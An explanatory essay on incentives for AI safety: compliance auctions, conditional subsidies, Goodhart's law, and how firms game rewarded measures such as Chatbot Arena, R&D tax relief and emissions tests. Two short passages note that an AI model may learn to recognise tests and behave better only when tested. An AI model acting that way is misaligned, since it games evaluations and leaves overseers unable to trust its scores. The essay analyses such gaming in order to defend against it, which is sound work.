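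Suppose the premium's value to different firms is spread evenly between zero and $10 million. A firm that values it at *v* million dollars then spends an extra *v*²/20 million. A firm that values the premium at $6 million spends an extra $1.8 million and outbids the 60% of firms that value it less. Its expected winnings are $3.6 million, so it expects to gain $1.8 million. Raising the extra spending to $3.2 million would increase its chance of winning to 80% but reduce its expected gain to $1.6 million. Lowering it to $0.8 million would also reduce the expected gain to $1.6 million.

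The premium can attract firms that would otherwise stay out. If passing costs a firm $20 million and deployment is worth $19 million to it, the firm would lose $1 million by entering under a simple pass mark. In the auction, it expects a net gain of $0.8 million.

In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues found that the auction increased firms' spending on compliance by upwards of 20% and participation by upwards of 15%. Both figures depend on how much it costs to pass the threshold. The gain in participation nearly disappears when that cost is very low or very high. If firms' values are evenly spread, the formula implies that spending rises by about 19% when passing costs a quarter of the most that any firm could gain, and by about 10% when it costs three quarters. The simulations assume that firms bid as the theory predicts, so they don't show what real companies would do.

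The auction does better in this comparison because firms that meet the simple pass mark get no premium. Since half the entrants win the auction, the regulator could instead give every entrant half the premium at about the same cost. The firm in the example would then gain $3 million from the payment instead of $1.8 million, but would spend only the minimum. A flat payment would therefore attract more firms than the auction but get less compliance from those that enter.

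The premium also has to be large, because a firm won't spend more on extra compliance than the premium is worth to it. Bornstein and colleagues mention tax credits of $10,000 and, as an illustration, a model worth $3 billion to Google. A $10,000 credit would lead Google to spend at most $10,000 more on compliance, so faster approval would probably be a much stronger incentive.

Random pairing adds luck, since the two best models may be paired with each other and one of them will get nothing. The regulator could reduce this luck by giving each firm a share of the premium based on its rank, with the median firm getting half.

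A more serious problem is the assumption that a higher score always costs more and reflects real compliance. To support the link between score and cost, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender from photographs of faces. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50%, the average gap in equalised odds fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This shows that one honest way to improve fairness costs more, because the developer has to collect more data. But a classifier that labels every face "female" satisfies equalised odds perfectly and costs almost nothing, so the regulator would have to require accuracy as well.

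Even if every extra point costs more, firms may spend the money on tuning. With *g* = (1, 2), tuning produces 80% of the score, so firms in an auction based on that score would compete mostly on tuning.

### When competition already pays for safety

A payer shouldn't spend money on safety work that firms would do anyway. Tsoy's model of travel agencies that build chatbots on one provider's language model helps identify such work. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, which lets it take customers from its rivals. It ignores their losses, so it invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

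The effect depends on the number of agencies, *m*, and on the similarity of their services, *γ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. An agency that cuts its costs gains (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times as much as the industry does. With five agencies and *γ* = 0.8, this ratio is about 3.7. In that case, if *β*, the exponent in the model's formula for accident costs, is 0.5, the agencies aim for about 2.4 times as much effective safety data as would maximise their joint profit.

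Customers also benefit when costs fall. If we count their gains as buyers, but not the harm that accidents do to them, the agencies aim too high only if *γ*²(*m* − 1) + *γ* is greater than 2. This expression equals 3.36 for the five agencies, but it can never exceed 2 for two firms. So competition is more likely to give firms enough reason to invest in safety when many of them sell similar products and errors cost them money. But with more rivals, each firm sells less, so it has less reason to invest and aims for less safety data.

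The provider, by contrast, depends on access fees. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it gets half of the surplus from its safety work but pays the whole cost. With per-token fees, its share in the five-agency example is about 35%. Under a subscription, if the agencies do some safety training of their own and the usefulness of the provider's data grows with the square root of its quantity, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

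Agencies may do less safety training when the provider does more, but this doesn't necessarily make their chatbots less safe. Suppose each agency aims for 100 units of effective safety data. If the provider supplies 60, each agency adds 40. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 80, each agency adds only 20, and the total is still 100. The subsidy may save money, because the provider does once what five agencies would otherwise do separately. But a payer who wants safer chatbots should subsidise the agencies in this case. Subsidising the provider makes the chatbots safer if the agencies do no safety training of their own.

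A minimum standard of 90 units for the finished chatbots would change nothing, since the market already produces 100. A standard of 120 would raise the total to at least 120, and the provider would supply no less than before. A standard that applied only to the provider's model would raise the total only if it required more than 100 units. Strict standards also reduce profits, and could make agencies give up the model or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but they require funding.

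*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a less reassuring result under different assumptions. In its model of one general-purpose developer and one specialist that adapts the developer's technology, weak regulation that doesn't apply to both can make the product less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to the paper's formula for safety costs and to its not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. Since both results are theoretical, a payer who sets a standard for a vendor should also check whether the vendor's model supplier has cut back on safety.

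### Subsidies that depend on a safety standard

Developers racing to build the most advanced AI may react to a subsidy by taking more risks. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their resources between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes them safer only if safety improves faster than performance as spending grows. Subsidising only the somewhat more careful developer can also backfire, because its rival may take more risks to catch up. A very large subsidy avoids this by putting one developer so far ahead that it faces little pressure from rivals, but few payers could afford such a subsidy.

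*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of that work, suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, by the same team, compares three policies: a subsidy for safety research alone, a subsidy on all spending for developers certified to meet a safety standard, and a penalty for those who fail it. The second and third can be significantly more cost-effective than the first and produce significantly more safety.

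Suppose two developers are in a race where each earns 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Rushing earns a developer 1 more whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 1. A subsidy of 1.2 for meeting a safety standard makes care the better choice, and costs the funder 2.4 when both qualify. A fine of 1.2 for failing the standard has the same effect but costs the funder only enforcement. Both developers might even welcome the fine, since they would meet the standard, avoid paying it, and each earn 3 instead of 1. A subsidy for safety research makes care cheaper, but a developer could collect it and still rush.

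The subsidy has to depend on how safe the developer will be after receiving it. If the payer simply picks the developer with the best record, that developer may become less careful once it has the money, and its rivals may take more risks to keep up.

Rewards and penalties also affect the pace of development. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) finds that punishment can slow unsafe developers but can also hold back innovation, while rewards can speed up development and keep it safe. A payer who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might prefer a penalty, especially since a subsidy on all of a certified developer's spending also pays for more powerful models.

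The case for conditional subsidies depends on an auditor being able to tell whether a developer meets the standard. If the test is as distorted as *g* = (1, 2), developers will reach the standard with two units of tuning to the test for every unit of real safety work. A subsidy for research spending doesn't reward such tuning, although officials then have to decide what counts as safety research. A payer with only a weak test could start with a modest research subsidy, then make larger payments conditional on results once engineers hired to cheat the test can no longer do so cheaply.

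## How firms game a rewarded measure, and what limits it

Engineers hired to cheat a test can find some of its weak points, but a rewarded measure can also mislead a payer when nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can stop reflecting the property it is meant to measure. Only one of them requires someone whose goals differ from the payer's.

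### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In the *regressional* form, a payer who picks the highest scores also picks firms that were lucky, because the test has ordinary error. Suppose firms' true scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 6, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 3. A firm that scores 85 then has an expected true score of 70 + 15 × 36/(36 + 9) = 82. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is mild here because the firm with the highest score still has the highest expected true score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the problem gets much worse if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality. Among the top scores, a higher score can then mean lower quality. This could happen if a few poor models had been trained on the test's answers.

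The *extremal* form appears when a payer selects chatbots far outside the range in which it checked the measure. Among chatbots that decline to answer 5% to 20% of questions, those that give the fewest wrong answers may also be the most useful. But if a payer rewards whichever chatbot gives the fewest wrong answers, the winner may be one that declines 95% of questions.

In the *causal* form, the payer's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose firms with detailed risk registers have fewer accidents because careful managers both keep registers and prevent accidents. To help more firms qualify for a reward, a government gives every applicant a completed register. Firms with careless managers now have registers too, but their managers are no more careful than before.

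Only the *adversarial* form involves gaming. If a payer offers $1,000 for each security flaw that a firm finds and fixes in its own product, the firm can add flaws and then fix them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones.

Adding test items reduces the regressional error. A payer can guard against the extremal form by checking whether the top scorers are still useful, and against the causal form by trying a policy on a few firms first. These steps don't stop a firm that is looking for a way around the rule.

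### Gaming, fraud and honest overfitting

Suppose a vendor's shortlisting tool scores 92 on the payer's test but 84 on new applications. The gap could reflect overfitting, gaming or fraud. It is overfitting if the engineers tried 50 versions on the same practice items and kept the one that scored best, believing it was better. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. It is gaming if they noticed that every test application used the same layout and tuned the tool to that layout, knowing that this wouldn't help real applicants. Gaming of this kind may not break any rule. It is fraud if they submitted a different tool from the one they sell and said it was the same.

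The payer can't distinguish these cases by the eight-point gap alone, so it has to find out what the engineers knew and what the vendor said. A vendor that overfitted honestly should receive whatever reward a score of 84 earns. The payer should respond to gaming by improving the test and to fraud by penalizing the vendor.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and converts the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model anonymously and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The model it then made public ranked second, according to the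 paper's conference version.

A firm gains by picking the best score even if all the versions are equally good. When the researchers entered one of their own models twice, it scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high on average.

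Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores were within the margin of error. They were, but a developer who publishes only its best score exploits that error. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. This is compatible with the larger figure, because more votes reduce the noise in a score.

Arena had a stronger case against the paper's claim that testing ten versions could add about 100 points. That number came from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the versions differed. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticise.

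New votes correct for luck, but not for tuning a model to please voters. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed version of Llama 4 was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted after release. A developer that lists a model early must also confirm that it will release the identical model. But developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time.

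Firms can also report selectively outside of leaderboards by keeping a whole test private, as some New York employers did when they paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them.

### Leaked and familiar questions

A model can also score well because it has seen the questions. If it can answer 60% of questions it hasn't seen, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.8 × 60 + 20 = 68%.

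Training on questions that merely resemble the test can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. With no Arena data, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar questions, was 23.5%. With 70%, it was 49.9%. The extra data had limited benefits for other tasks, which suggests that the model had mostly adapted to the test. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

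Developers with more models on the leaderboard also collect more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

These findings weaken Arbel's argument that prestige, unlike a tax credit, "cannot be reliably fabricated". Arbel says a lab can't consistently fake the achievement needed to top a public leaderboard. Yet Meta took second place on Arena, a leading leaderboard, with a version of its model customised for Arena's voters. But Arena soon objected in public, so the episode fits the weaker claim that faked prestige doesn't last. Solutions to the safety challenges on Arbel's proposed leaderboard should also be harder to fake than popularity, provided outsiders can check them before anyone gets a medal.

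### Ordinary spending relabelled as research

Firms can game a reward based on spending rather than test results by relabelling other expenses in their accounts. China offered tax cuts to firms whose research and development (R&D) spending exceeded a set share of their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that some firms relabelled administrative expenses as R&D. In the journal version, they estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D, and conclude that a spending threshold works better than a tax credit when relabelling is common. This is a reason for caution about the proposed American tax credit for safety research.

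Matrix, the invented developer, reports $40 million of safety research. If the Chinese share of relabelled spending applied to it, $9.7 million of that would be relabelled and would earn $2.4 million in credits. The true share could be higher, because product development is harder to distinguish from safety work than administrative costs are from research.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, initially underestimated error and fraud in R&D tax relief. It first put the rate for 2020–21 at 3.6%, then raised it to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, after overhauling its method and examining claims in detail after payment (International Accounting Bulletin reported both figures). The estimate includes honest mistakes as well as deliberate abuse, but HMRC cites claims for spending outside qualifying research as a common error. The rate fell from 17.6% in 2021–22 to 9.9% in 2022–23 after HMRC increased its checks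 and tightened the rules, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025).

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen couldn't sell its diesel cars in the United States unless they passed an emissions test. Its engineers began designing a new engine in 2006, but found that they couldn't both meet the limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers. They wrote software that recognised the test's published sequence of speeds and ran the car in a mode that met the standard. The car switched modes on the road and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that the company sold about 590,000 cars this way.

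Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators false explanations for more than 18 months. They also changed the software to detect tests more reliably by using the steering wheel's angle.

Volkswagen committed fraud by lying to regulators about what its cars did. An AI developer could end up with a similar gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use without lying, since a model can learn to recognise tests even if nobody programs it to. In either case, repeating the official test more carefully would not reveal the problem.

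### Paying doctors for recorded care

A payment scheme in British general practice is a better example of a reward that did some good and also distorted behaviour. From April 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid doctors' practices for meeting more than 150 indicators, such as checking the feet of patients with diabetes. The payments made up 20% to 25% of practices' income. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of what happened when the payments began and ended. The table shows the median change in recorded quality, in percentage points, compared with the level expected from earlier trends.

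| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded care, once payments began | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Care that was never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Rewarded care, once payments stopped | −10.7 | −12.8 |

The small gain at three years may understate the scheme's effect. Recorded care was already improving before 2004, and the comparison assumes it would have kept improving at the same rate. Some indicators were also close to 100%.

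Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts such a decline in unrewarded care when pay depends on only some tasks. But the decline is small, and the figures come from 19 indicators in a single study, *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011).

Ho and colleagues also cite clear evidence of gaming. Blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of year, and were at the payment target. Some of the scheme's gains and losses probably reflect what doctors recorded rather than what they did for patients. Hospital admissions for the conditions it covered fell relative to other admissions, but deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than expected from trends in similar countries.

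### When a score can reward real improvement

A firm can raise its score by gaming the measure or by making real improvements, which the payer wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a scoring rule can make real improvement the best strategy.

In their example, a teacher sees only a student's test and homework scores. To put their numbers in hours, suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to only the test score, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to only the homework score. Cheating is the fastest way to raise either score. But if the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as each score has between one third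 and two thirds of the weight.

To replace an hour of studying without lowering either score, the student would need 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying. That is 1⅓ hours in total, so studying is more efficient. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours, so no rule that rewards higher scores could persuade the student to study.

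Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no such rule can encourage the desired activity if the undesirable ones can replace it in less time, and that otherwise some weighted sum of the scores will. A payer who only wants to encourage that activity therefore gains nothing by using a more complicated formula.

Adding a second measure helps only if the same trick doesn't raise both. If one form of cheating added 3 points an hour to both the test score and the homework score, the student could get the same scores from 40 minutes of cheating as from an hour of studying, however the two were weighted. Similarly, a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test could raise its scores for honesty, robustness and fairness together. The theory also assumes that the payer knows how fast each activity raises each score, but a payer can only estimate this.

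### Defences and their costs

Held-out tests stop a model from using memorised answers, and replacing items regularly limits the damage when some leak. Similarly, it would have been harder for Volkswagen's software to detect an emissions test if regulators had varied the sequence of speeds. But new items cost money in every round and may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the tester has to reuse some items to compare results over time, and those may leak.

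The evidence for held-out tests is mixed. Models did about equally well on the public and private questions of *AA-Omniscience*, but their developers had no money at stake. Arena gets new questions from its visitors every day, yet developers could still pick the best of many attempts. A payer should therefore also limit the number of attempts and record them all. Keeping the scoring rule secret is less promising. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can infer a rule from the decisions it produces and that secrecy favours insiders. A payer can instead publish the rule and hide only the questions.

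Random inspection has the best experimental support, although the evidence comes from outside AI. The reform that cut false pollution reports in Gujarat by about 80% included back-checks of randomly chosen readings, but it also changed who chose and paid the auditors. HMRC now runs a mandatory random enquiry programme, and BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* reports that estimated error and fraud in R&D tax reliefs had fallen to 5.9% for 2024–25. HMRC also made other changes, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the programme. Even after this fall, the National Audit Office reports a qualified audit opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because of material fraud and error in these reliefs.

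Inspections burden honest firms, so a payer will want to inspect only a few, but then the penalty has to be large to deter cheating. Suppose a firm can get a $100,000 bonus only by cheating, and has a 5% chance of an inspection that would expose it. It keeps the bonus 95% of the time, so cheating loses money on average only if the fine is more than 19 times the bonus, or $1.9 million. A small firm might go bankrupt before paying that, in which case more frequent inspections would deter it better than a larger fine.

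The advice to combine several unlike measures follows from Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof, but nobody has shown that it works in an AI reward scheme. The measures should differ in method, for example an automated attack test, an inspection of real decisions and interviews with users. Having many measures isn't enough, and the British doctors' scheme still left some care unrewarded with more than 150 indicators. Each added method makes the scheme more expensive, and the weight given to each measure is harder to justify when the results can't easily be compared.

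Measuring outcomes in use exposed Volkswagen, and its settlement with the US government required it to test cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment. For AI, a payer could examine a random sample of a system's real work, but this requires access to private data, and a firm could improve its results by turning away difficult users. Who keeps the records also matters, since doctors whose pay depended on their patients' blood pressure took the readings themselves. Ho and colleagues recommend independent measurement instead of data reported for payment.

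A payer can delay part of the reward until such evidence arrives, but this is untested for AI. At a 10% interest rate, a dollar paid three years late is worth about 75 cents, and the delay hurts small firms most because they find it hardest to borrow. A short delay may also be useless against deliberate concealment. Volkswagen's deception started with model year 2009 cars, but EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the regulator's formal notice to September 2015.

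If rewards are paid up front and recovered later when necessary, honest firms don't have to wait for their money. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan to recapture tax benefits from unsafe AI developers is only a proposal, but governments already impose large penalties for fraud. Volkswagen's penalties and settlements in the United States for its emissions cheating came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. The threat of punishment hadn't prevented the cheating, presumably because the people involved expected to hide it. If the terms of the reward don't distinguish fraud from overfitting, honest firms may decline to take part for fear of having to repay money they have already spent.

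Protecting whistleblowers could shorten the time that firms conceal gaming. In July 2012, Volkswagen engineers explained the software to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. Outsiders published their road tests 20 months later. An engineer with a safe way to report the software might have exposed it sooner, though we can't tell from this case whether anyone would have done so. Brundage and colleagues propose related legal protection for outside researchers and auditors who act in good faith. No one has tested whether either kind of protection would reduce gaming of AI rewards. Insiders' reports may reveal trade secrets. They can also be mistaken or malicious, so a payer would still have to test the product before taking any money back.
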